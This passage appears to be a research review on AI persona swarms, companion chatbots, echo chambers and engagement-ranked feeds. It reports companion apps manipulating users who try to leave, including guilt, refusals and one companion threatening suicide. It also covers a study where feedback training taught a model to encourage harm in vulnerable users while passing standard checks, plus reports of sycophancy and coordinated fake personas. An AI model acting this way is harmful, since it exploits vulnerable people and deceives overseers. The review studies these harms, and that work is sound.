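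The study covered only Twitter and did not randomly assign who saw the posts, so it cannot rule out a small effect or an effect on Facebook. It does show that many posts can have very little effect when most of them reach people who already agree.

### Swarms and the shared public argument

Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues argue in a 2026 article in *Science* that AI could overcome some of these limits. They describe "swarms" of AI-controlled personas that keep a stable identity and memory, join online communities, coordinate with one another and adjust their tactics to people's responses. A swarm could run with very few employees, compared with the hundreds the Russian agency needed.

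A swarm could influence what people say without winning arguments. If dozens of apparently independent members of a forum express the same view, other members may conclude that most people hold it and change what they say, or keep quiet. A swarm could also create a different false majority in each community, so that every group believes the public is on its side. That would increase perceived polarisation even if nobody's own opinion changed. The article bases its warning on what the technology can do and does not measure the effect of any actual swarm. The fake accounts that Tadepalli describes had to reply to themselves, which suggests that creating many accounts is easier than getting real people to engage with them.

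The loss of a shared public debate is harder still to test. Opinion surveys would not detect the harm done when opponents cannot answer what a campaign's chatbot tells voters in private. Researchers would need transcripts to detect it, because they would have to compare what the same campaign told different voters.

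## How chatbots and companion apps act on emotional need

Political chatbots struggle because few voters want to talk to them, whereas people return to companion chatbots by choice and tell them things they may tell nobody else. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults before an experiment reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A third had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% had done so daily. Most of these users had turned to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps.

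### From disclosure to attachment

A chatbot can gain influence over a lonely or distressed person who grows attached to it. This attachment can form when the user discloses something personal and the chatbot responds in a way that feels attentive. It then becomes easier to hold the user's attention, sell them something or give them advice.

People readily share personal information with chatbots. Participants in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues rated their comfort with doing so at 68 out of 100 on average, although some of them were talking to a chatbot that the researchers had deliberately made cold. People may share a little more when the chatbot has a memory. When Akbulut and colleagues counted the pieces of personal information in participants' messages, the number rose over five days in every group, but fastest with the chatbot that had a memory. Those participants did not report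 disclosing more than anyone else, so they may not have noticed that they were sharing more.

A chatbot's response can feel better than a friend's. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, points out that a companion is always available, seems to understand, validates what the user feels and does not appear to judge. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults about their romantic relationships with AI. One told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that retreating was "a very smart thing to do", and she began to ask for its judgement more often.

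Psychologists recognise attachment by four signs: people seek closeness to someone, suffer when separated, turn to them for comfort and draw enough confidence from them to explore the world. De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four, though the evidence for the last is thin. In one survey, users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) mentions earlier research which found that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion. However, these people chose to use a companion app. In a similar survey, ChatGPT users felt less close to the chatbot than to any of the people in their lives.

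People can also become attached to a chatbot without looking for a relationship. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 popular posts from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners and found that relationships often began while someone was using a chatbot for an ordinary task.

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, extras and adverts, so users' attachment has commercial value. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees, who is autistic, thought his companion was worth $40 because it could "relate" to his family's failure to understand him. It had told him that its own family hated its autism. Attachment may also make users welcome advice more, but the measured effects are small. Kirk and colleagues found that a chatbot that sought a relationship raised users' reliance on it, including acting on its advice, by 2.7 points out of 100 compared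 with one that avoided doing so. Neither their trial nor Akbulut and colleagues' tested whether attached users spend more.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

The best-documented use of emotion to hold users' attention comes when they try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular companion apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and classified the app's reply.

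Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, used none. It promotes wellbeing, belongs to a public benefit corporation and had no adverts or paid extras at the time. Its result shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them, but Flourish differs from the other apps in too many ways to prove that the profit motive explains the gap.

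The researchers then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 Americans chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye message and received a randomly chosen reply. In another, 1,137 people read the same manipulative replies, or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
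|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hint of something to come ("I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Refusal to let the user go ("No, you're not going") | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Pressure to answer ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complaint that it is too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Claim to need the user ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |

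Another 3% of the manipulative replies in the audit simply ignored the goodbye, and some replies combined tactics.

The paper's headline claim is that manipulation increased engagement by "up to 14×". This refers to the number of messages, which rose from 0.23 per person after a neutral goodbye to 3.60 after the hint. The multiple is so large because people sent almost nothing after a neutral goodbye. Time spent rose about sixfold, to just over a minute and a half.

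Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, while anger helped explain why people answered the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Many also replied out of politeness. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. One participant, whose companion had pleaded not to be left alone, answered "You take care of yourself too".

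The hint kept people longest but did not increase their desire to abandon the app, so competition between apps is unlikely to eliminate it. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked equally well after 5-minute and 15-minute conversations, so it does not depend on attachment. It may exploit ordinary curiosity and good manners more than loneliness.

Every conversation in the audit was short and started fresh, so the audit measures how the apps treat a new user. Its percentages are shares of goodbyes, not of all conversations. In three sets of real chatbot conversations, only 12% to 23% contained a goodbye, though more than half of the longest ones did.

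### Companions that resist being left

Users in longer relationships received stronger pleas. One student told Chen and Hiniker that when he complained to his companion about being tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He then asked what was worrying it. Another interviewee's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved it. A third interviewee received notifications from her companion while visiting her boyfriend, including one asking why she was "with a person and not me right now".

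In the most serious case, a woman tried to leave her AI companion because it had become insulting and possessive, and it replied that it would kill itself if she did. She knew it was not a real person, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off AI relationships.

Chen and Hiniker call such features "Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns", designs that exploit the human impulse to build and look after relationships for the benefit of the product. Their study is good evidence that this happens, but it cannot establish how often, because they interviewed only 16 people and found them through online forums and public posts about their AI relationships.

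De Freitas suggests why such pleas might work. People are motivated to seek comfort from those they are attached to and to comfort those who seem to need it. Someone who leaves a companion that claims to be suffering therefore loses a source of comfort and abandons something that seems to be in distress. The farewell experiment gives this idea little support, because guilt had no detectable role in keeping people there and claims of need kept them for less time than any other tactic. But the participants had met the chatbot only 15 minutes earlier and had little reason to feel responsible for it, so the idea still needs testing on long-term users.

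### Deliberate design and training on approval

A transcript of a clingy companion does not show who made it clingy. The company may have instructed it to behave that way. Freire and colleagues use the term "anthropomorphic design" for human-like features that developers add on purpose, such as names, voices and emotional language, and distinguish it from people's own tendency to see a mind in the system. On some apps, users write the characters. A user wrote the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a character with a mental illness from a book. The farewell audit also used popular characters on three of the apps, so some of the pleas it recorded may have come from characters whose creators had made them needy.

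Training can also make a model clingy without anyone asking for it. If developers reward a model for replies that users approve of, and some users approve of harmful ones, training will favour those harmful replies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and simulated users who rated each conversation thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round, the researchers trained the model towards the replies with a thumbs up and away from those with a thumbs down.

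In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs or stealing. Some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and the text describing these users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The others rewarded sensible advice. The chatbot learned to encourage users when the hints appeared and continued to advise everyone else properly, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. It did not need to understand vulnerability, because training strengthened harmful encouragement only in conversations that contained the hints.

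Such targeting is hard to detect. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none from a vulnerable user. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety examples to the training and using another model to filter out bad conversations. Both helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

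The experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour when it is rewarded. But the researchers built that reward themselves, and real users may leave weaker clues or punish bad advice more often. The general problem later appeared in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. OpenAI did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable people.

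Some developers have openly optimised for engagement. In 2023, Chai's developers reported that choosing replies a model predicted would keep users talking raised retention by more than 30%. Yet two years later, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five apps found to manipulate users. Rewarding engagement evidently does not lead to any particular tactic, and regulators would have to test for each one.

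### What happens over days and weeks

Experiments that follow people over time give better evidence on attachment than those limited to a single chat. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, which adds to the trials by Kirk and Akbulut and their colleagues.

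| Trial | People and length | Attachment or dependence | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 people, 5 days | Closeness grew equally with and without personalisation | No result reported |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 people, 4 weeks | Chatbots that sought a relationship caused more attachment | No detectable effect on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection |
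| Fang and colleagues | 981 people, 4 weeks | Higher among heavier users | Slightly lower on average by the end, but higher among heavier users |

Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's manner directly. They identified a direction in the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as expressing feelings or showing personal interest in the user. By adding or subtracting this direction, they made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to intensely warm. Each participant talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday, either about personal matters or about British politics. Half of the chatbots could draw on earlier conversations.

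Participants found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones, but the gap shrank from 11 points out of 100 in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Over the month, participants felt less understood and ended conversations sadder, and their sadness rose faster with the warm versions. Participants who had used a warm version also expressed a wish for future AI companionship that was 5.8 points stronger. Kirk and colleagues compare this to dependence, in which people keep wanting something they like less and less.

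About 23% of participants individually fitted that pattern. There was one extra case for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one (about 4 in a hundred), and one for every 11 who also discussed personal matters instead of politics. "Wanting" here meant sadness when a conversation ended, not addiction. The average rise came mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access, so some of it may have been ordinary regret that the study was over.

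Moderate warmth had the strongest effect, and the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level. The most intense version put people off. Developers usually collect ratings after single conversations, when warmth is most appealing, so ordinary training may give it too much weight. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they became steadily more relationship-seeking over that period. Training could explain this trend, though companies may also have made their chatbots friendlier on purpose.

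Memory had little effect in either trial that tested it. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, closeness over the five days averaged 4.18 when the chatbot had a memory, 4.22 when it had a profile from a questionnaire and 4.16 when it had neither. In the longer trial, memory did not increase the chatbot's appeal or affect users' health, although it made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend. The warm versions seemed more personalised than the cold ones even to people whose chatbot remembered nothing, so a friendly manner can apparently make people feel known.

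Akbulut and colleagues did find one worrying difference between kinds of personalisation. After a week of asking a chatbot for relationship advice, people who had used the ordinary version or the one with a memory felt less comfortable turning to friends, acquaintances and experts. Those whose chatbot had a questionnaire profile showed no such decline with friends and experts. The researchers suggest that a chatbot with a ready-made profile of its user feels more like a machine and so replaces people less easily. They measured only how people expected to feel, not whether they stopped confiding in friends.

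### Evidence that companions relieve loneliness

Several experiments suggest that AI companions help lonely people, at least for a while. In research by De Freitas and colleagues, talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger and more than watching YouTube or writing a journal. People seemed to benefit mainly because they felt heard. The benefit recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up from day to day.

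Longer-term benefits are also possible. De Freitas describes a six-week trial in which a wellness companion improved students' wellbeing and reduced their loneliness compared with students who received no app. The trial doesn't show whether the chatbot itself helped or whether any regular supportive activity would have done the same. In a survey, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent their suicide. Nobody can verify such reports, but dismissing them would be reckless.

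People may still do more good than chatbots. Another trial found that texting a randomly assigned human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot. The human pairs had an advantage because they had met briefly beforehand, and De Freitas notes that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions.

These results are compatible with the trial by Kirk and colleagues. There too, people felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cold one, but the benefit shrank over the month, and their emotional and social health was no better at the end. A companion app can relieve loneliness for an evening without reducing it in the long term. The same app can also comfort its users and manipulate them when they try to leave, so evidence of relief does not refute the evidence of manipulation.

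### Why heavy use does not settle the cause

The most widely repeated result from the trial by Fang and colleagues is that people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. Researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different topics, but not to different amounts of use. They asked for at least five minutes a day, but participants decided how long they spent, and their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28.

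The preregistered questions in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) concerned the type of chatbot and the topic of conversation, not the amount of use. Heavy use might displace friends, lonely people might use the chatbot more, or something else, such as an illness that keeps a person at home, might cause both heavy use and loneliness.

Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps but does not correct for later events. Suppose a man's partner moves out in the second week, and he becomes lonelier and spends his evenings talking to the chatbot. His loneliness at the start was normal, so the adjustment cannot account for the break-up, and the analysis would link his heavy use to his later loneliness.

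Adjusting for time spent weakens even the randomised comparisons. After this adjustment, people who used a voice chatbot were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. But voice also affected how long people used the chatbot, so comparing voice and text users who spent the same time means comparing different kinds of people, which undoes part of the randomisation.

The small overall fall in loneliness is equally hard to interpret, because the trial had no group without a chatbot. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain it. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to heavy, light or no use. Kirk and colleagues came closer by comparing their participants with 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once. A month of personal conversations made no detectable difference to emotional health, while a month of political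 ones was associated with a slight improvement. Personal conversations may therefore have taken time from something more useful, but participants were not randomly divided between the two studies.

### The lawsuits

Average effects also reveal little about rare but serious harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,028 people would have an 82% chance of including no such user. Among hundreds of millions of users, the same rate would mean tens of thousands of people seriously harmed.

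Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, studied 114 conversation histories donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They found signs of emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or deferring to the chatbot's judgement, in 63.2% of the histories and visible harm in 10.5%. A single sign was enough for a history to count as showing overreliance, and only about one in ten of the users' messages contained any. Overreliance did not always accompany harm, and transcripts can miss harm that happens outside the conversations.

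The best-known lawsuit is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary of the complaint, he had become deeply attached to a chatbot character, experienced it as a romantic partner and withdrawn from offline activities. The company argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the case to proceed and declined to rule at that stage that the output was speech.

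In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and other families' cases in Colorado, New York and Texas. No jury therefore decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths and injuries.

Makers of general-purpose chatbots face similar claims. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had deepened their son's isolation and helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. Seven more suits were filed against the company that month, four of them over suicides.

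Both families relied partly on product liability law, which can hold a company responsible for a defective product even if it intended no harm. A company may therefore gain little by arguing that its chatbot's behaviour emerged in training rather than by design. Each family would still have to prove that the behaviour contributed to the death, when the person may also have been ill, isolated or distressed for other reasons.

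## What echo chambers are and how common they are

The families suing chatbot companies say that their children withdrew from the people around them. The worry about filter bubbles and echo chambers is that people become cut off from other opinions, which can happen to someone with plenty of friends. People often use "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" interchangeably, but the terms describe different problems, so evidence against one may not count against the other.

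### Missing voices and distrusted voices

In an interview with The Marginalian (2011), Pariser defined a filter bubble as "the personal universe of information that you live in online". *Disease and Cure?*, a review of *Republic.com*, explains that Sunstein feared a "Daily Me", a personalised news service that would act as an echo chamber for its reader's existing views.

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2018) defines an epistemic bubble as a social structure that leaves out relevant voices and so gives its members inadequate information. A filter bubble is an epistemic bubble produced by technology. People can also form epistemic bubbles by moving to a like-minded neighbourhood or getting all their news from friends. For example, friends who are all professors of aesthetics may pass on all the news about opera but miss their country's slide into fascism.

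Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community whose members trust one another far more than they trust outsiders. The community creates this gap by discrediting outsiders and boosting the authority of insiders. To belong, people must accept certain core beliefs, including beliefs that justify the distrust. Nguyen bases this account on research by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, who studied the American radio host Rush Limbaugh. Limbaugh's listeners heard about opposing views, but he gave them reasons to distrust anyone who held those views.

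Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers need different remedies. People in an epistemic bubble have no reason to reject a missing fact, so showing it to them may be enough. In an echo chamber, exposure to outside views can backfire. If a leader predicts that outsiders will deny the group's beliefs, every denial makes the leader look more reliable.

Nguyen's example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child-trafficking ring in a Washington pizza restaurant. Edgar Welch, a member of an online forum that promoted the theory, entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered to the police. Other members of the forum decided he was a paid actor.

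This example only partly supports Nguyen, because what Welch saw changed his own mind, although his account did not persuade the others. GPT-4's success in weakening belief in conspiracy theories also suggests that people who hold such beliefs can be persuaded, though they may not have been in echo chambers. Nguyen's claim that mere exposure has no effect is therefore probably too strong, but a more varied feed may well achieve little if its readers distrust the new sources.

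### Four ways to measure enclosure

| Measure | What researchers do | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of like-minded sources | Count how many posts in a feed come from the user's own side | Whatever the user sees elsewhere |
| Network clustering | Map who follows, befriends or reposts whom, and test whether the links stay within groups | What people read without reacting |
| Breadth of news diet | Survey people about the outlets they use, or track their browsing | Forgotten sources in surveys, and posts inside apps in tracking data |
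| Trust in outside sources | Ask people how far they believe sources outside their group | Whether the distrust is deserved |

Whether a study finds echo chambers depends largely on how it measures them. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 129 studies and classed 76 as supporting the existence or effects of echo chambers, 27 as mixed and 26 as offering little or no support. But 85 of the studies analysed social media data, mostly by mapping networks, and such studies tend to find clusters. Studies of people's whole media diet mostly found no substantial echo chambers.

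Even on one platform, whether researchers find echo chambers can depend on which links between users they map. Members of the Catalan parliament formed separate groups in one network of their relations on Twitter, but not in the network of their retweets.

Hardly any of the studies that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed defined echo chambers in terms of trust, so most tested for epistemic bubbles, even if they used another name. Nguyen makes the same criticism of researchers who dismiss echo chambers because people visit a wide range of news sites. Trust is also difficult to interpret. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to distrust most of the people around them, so a survey that finds deep distrust does not by itself show that the distrust is mistaken.

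An invented example shows why data from one platform are not enough. Suppose Maria comes across 100 political news items a week.

| Where Maria sees them | From her own side | Neutral | From the other side | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media platform | 36 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Public broadcaster's evening news | 0 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Her father's newspaper | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Whole diet | 36 | 47 | 17 | 100 |

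On the platform, 90% of what Maria sees comes from her own side, and a researcher with only those data would call her enclosed. Across all the media she uses, the share is 36%. But if she believes that the broadcaster and her father's newspaper both lie, she may still be in an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense, and neither percentage measures that.

### Like-minded sources on Facebook

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) provides the most complete figures for a single platform. It uses data on all active adult users in the United States in the summer of 2020, when about 231 million people used Facebook each month. Meta staff were part of the research team, but the academics controlled the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

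Facebook's software placed each user on a political scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). The researchers gave each page and group the average score of its audience, and counted friends, pages and groups scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 as belonging to neither side. The median user got 50.4% of the posts in their feed from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side.

| Share of a user's feed from like-minded sources | Share of users |
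|---|---|
| More than 75% | 20.6% |
| 50–75% | 30.6% |
| 25–50% | 25.6% |
| Less than 25% | 23.1% |

Most of these posts were not political. Political posts made up about 7% of what the median user saw, and news made up about the same share. Twenty-nine percent of users got more than three-quarters of their political posts from like-minded sources. Many people on Facebook therefore see little from people with opposing politics, but mainly because they have like-minded friends who post about other things.

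Nyhan and colleagues then tested whether a less like-minded feed would change people's attitudes. For three months around the 2020 presidential election, Facebook moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of a randomly chosen group, about half of the 23,377 volunteers. Such posts fell to 36.2% of what this group saw, compared with 53.7% for the other volunteers. Posts from the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and posts from sources on neither side made up the rest of the difference. The group also saw less uncivil language, but became more likely to react to the like-minded posts that remained.

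The change had no measurable effect on any of the eight main measures of attitudes, which included affective polarisation, the extremity of people's views and belief in false claims. The results rule out effects larger than about 0.12 standard deviations, which would be 3 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25.

This is strong evidence that a moderate cut in like-minded content has little effect within three months. It does not show what years of like-minded content had already done, or what would happen if people saw more of it, which the researchers chose not to test for ethical reasons. The result could mean that like-minded feeds are fairly harmless, or that users distrusted the other side too much for extra posts from it to matter. The experiment counts against the simplest version of the bubble theory, in which people would moderate their views if they saw more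 from the other side.

### Whole news diets

Researchers find far fewer people in echo chambers when they look at everything people read and watch. The Reuters Institute's research review, *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, describes a 2020 survey of seven countries in which about 2% of people in Britain used only left-leaning news sources and about 5% used only right-leaning ones. The shares were similar in most of the other countries, but more than 10% of Americans relied only on partisan news. In tracking data from the 2019 British general election, 2% of Labour voters and 4% of Conservative voters were in online echo chambers.

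In every country in the survey, far more people read no online news regularly than read only partisan news. Many people who did follow the news used a large outlet with a mixed audience, such as the BBC.

These figures do not contradict the 20.6% from Facebook, because a person can have a one-sided feed and still watch the evening news. But they may be somewhat too low. Tracking software does not reliably record what people see inside apps, and surveys depend on people's memory. The data are also several years old, and nobody in these studies was getting news from a chatbot.

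### What software chooses and what users choose

Researchers have generally found that people who get news through search engines and social media have more varied news diets than people who go straight to a news site, according to the Reuters Institute. This is the opposite of what would be expected if filter bubbles were the main problem. A search may turn up an outlet that the user would never have visited, and people come across news on social media while looking for something else. The increase is small, but it starts from a low base, since the median person in Britain used only one online news source a week. Most of these studies did not assign people to use search engines, so part of the difference may come from differences between the people who use them and those who don't.

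The evidence on YouTube is more mixed. Joe Whittaker and colleagues used "sock puppets", automated accounts that imitate users, and found that YouTube promoted extreme content to accounts that had shown an interest in it, while Reddit and Gab did not. But these accounts follow a script, and people may ignore what YouTube recommends. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) tracked Americans' browsing and found no evidence that recommendations were systematically causing people to watch far-right videos. What people watched on YouTube matched what they read elsewhere on the web.

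On X, formerly Twitter, researchers can more cleanly separate what users choose from what the software chooses. The "Following" feed shows posts from accounts the user has chosen, and the "For You" feed shows posts the software selects. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which 715 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the posts in both feeds. People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, such as tradition or care for others, but the software tended to promote posts that conflicted with those values. This may be because X gives replies a lot of weight and people often reply to argue.

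Users on X therefore seem to create the bubble themselves, while the software shows them posts from the other side. Seeing these posts may not make them better informed. If the posts are the ones most likely to start an argument, they could give users new reasons to distrust their opponents and so strengthen an echo chamber.

The software may also treat the two sides differently. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports that, compared with the Following feed, the For You feed showed left-leaning users over 22% more right-leaning content but showed right-leaning users 17% less left-leaning content. These are relative changes, so if 10% of a left-leaning user's Following feed leaned right, only about 12% of their For You feed would.

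### Platforms that lean one way

Users can also choose between whole platforms. *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared the news links that people shared on six platforms around the 2020 and 2024 US elections. In 2024, Bluesky leaned strongly to the left and Truth Social to the far right. On Twitter, the share of links to left and centre-left outlets fell from 64% in 2020 to 44% in 2024.

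Few people seem to have changed sides. Of 6,786 Twitter users who were active in both 2020 and 2024, 96% of those on the left and 87% of those on the right stayed on the same side. The combined users of Bluesky and X in 2024 looked much like the users of Twitter in 2020, which suggests that a mixed group had split between two platforms. If so, a study of either platform alone could miss the split, and making one platform's feed more diverse would not bring back the people who had left.

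But Di Martino and colleagues did not track individuals across platforms, so they could not establish that people had moved for political reasons. Someone who posts on Bluesky may still read X every day. The study also covered only people who share news links, and most users may behave differently.

### Rare but possibly influential

The evidence suggests that few people get all their news from partisan sources, at least outside the United States, but those who do can still matter. A fifth of American Facebook users in 2020 was about 48 million people, and even a much smaller group can dominate a discussion. Suppose 50 of a forum's 1,000 members are in an echo chamber and post 20 times a week, while everyone else posts once a week. The 50 write 1,000 posts and the other 950 members write 950, so 5% of the members write more than half of the posts.

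Something similar happens with false information. Hartmann and colleagues cite research by Choi and colleagues in which 10% of the communities built around well-connected users generated 36% of the retweets of false rumours. The Reuters Institute also concludes that small, highly active communities with strong views help shape public debates about science. Neither finding shows how many people change their views because of these groups.

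The argument also assumes that the most active people are the most enclosed in echo chambers, but the evidence on this is mixed. On Facebook, 21.1% of daily users got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources, almost the same share as among all users. In surveys, people who are more interested in politics tend to get more varied news and are less likely to be in an echo chamber. However, several studies of social media networks have found that more active users tend to be more enclosed.

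Both results could be correct. An activist may read the other side's newspapers to find something to attack, but repost only allies. That person would appear to be in an echo chamber on a map of reposts but not in a survey of news diets.

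## Whether personalised feeds polarise their users

Someone who gets news from a mix of sources can still come to dislike the opposing political side if most of what they see from it is hostile. Social media companies mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes and replies. Critics argue that this favours hostile and extreme posts even when nobody at the company intends it.

### How engagement ranking can favour extreme posts

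Suppose 100 people look at a list of articles about immigration. Sixty have moderate views and click on a moderate article, and 30% of them like it. The other 40 have strong views and click on an extreme article, and 50% of them like it.

| | Moderate article | Extreme article |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 60 | 40 |
| Likes | 18 | 20 |
| Score if only clicks count | 60 | 40 |
| Score if each like adds 20 points | 420 | 440 |

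If the software ranks articles only by clicks, it puts the moderate article first. If it counts each like as 20 extra clicks, it puts the extreme article first, even though fewer people clicked on it. The next visitors see the extreme article at the top, where people are more likely to click, and their clicks raise its score further. Personalisation can strengthen this loop because, if the software keeps separate rankings for left-wing and right-wing users, clicks from one side no longer offset clicks from the other.

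In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a model of this loop and tested it on people. They first asked 432 Americans to choose one of ten articles about the same event, listed in random order, and to say whether they would like or share it. Each step up the list made people about 9% more likely to click on an article, so they were roughly twice as likely to click on the top article as the bottom one. People favoured articles from their own side. About half of those with extreme views said they would like or share the article they chose, compared with 30% to 40% of everyone else.

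Another 1,534 people then used lists that changed in response to earlier participants' choices. Some lists were the same for everybody and ranked articles by clicks alone. Others were ranked separately for the left, the centre and the right, with a bonus for articles that people would have liked or shared. With the personalised lists, people on the left and right clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side, and 15% to 20% less often on centrist ones. Extreme right-wing articles averaged position 7.7 in the common lists but 3.2 in the lists for right-leaning users.

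The experiment shows that the loop can work, but its settings were extreme, with a like or share counting as much as 100 extra clicks. The researchers introduced the bonus and the personalisation together, so only their simulations separate the two effects, and these suggest that personalisation mattered more. The experiment measured what people clicked on and did not test whether their beliefs changed.

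The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an experiment in which feeds changed people's beliefs. A thousand Americans stated their views on six topics, read feeds of three posts and stated their views again. Feeds of posts that a participant's own political side had approved left people with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other ranking, yet participants rated these feeds as more "insightful". The feeds were very short, though, and the researchers asked about beliefs straight after participants read them.

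On Twitter, ranking by engagement favoured hostile posts. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the posts that Twitter's ranking selected with those in a chronological feed. The selected posts expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24), and they made readers feel worse about that side (by 0.17). Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggest that users see posts that conflict with their values partly because engagement is at best an indirect sign of what people say they care about.

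### Replacing the ranking with a chronological feed

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of ranking by removing it. They worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 American election. A randomly chosen group of volunteers on the two platforms saw the newest posts first for three months. The researchers hypothesised that this would reduce issue polarisation, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*.

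People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences. But their issue polarisation, affective polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly.

Another Meta experiment removed most reshared posts from people's feeds for three months. CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* reports that participants saw far less political news and knew less about current events, but their polarisation did not change significantly. Cutting posts from like-minded sources had no measurable effect on attitudes either.

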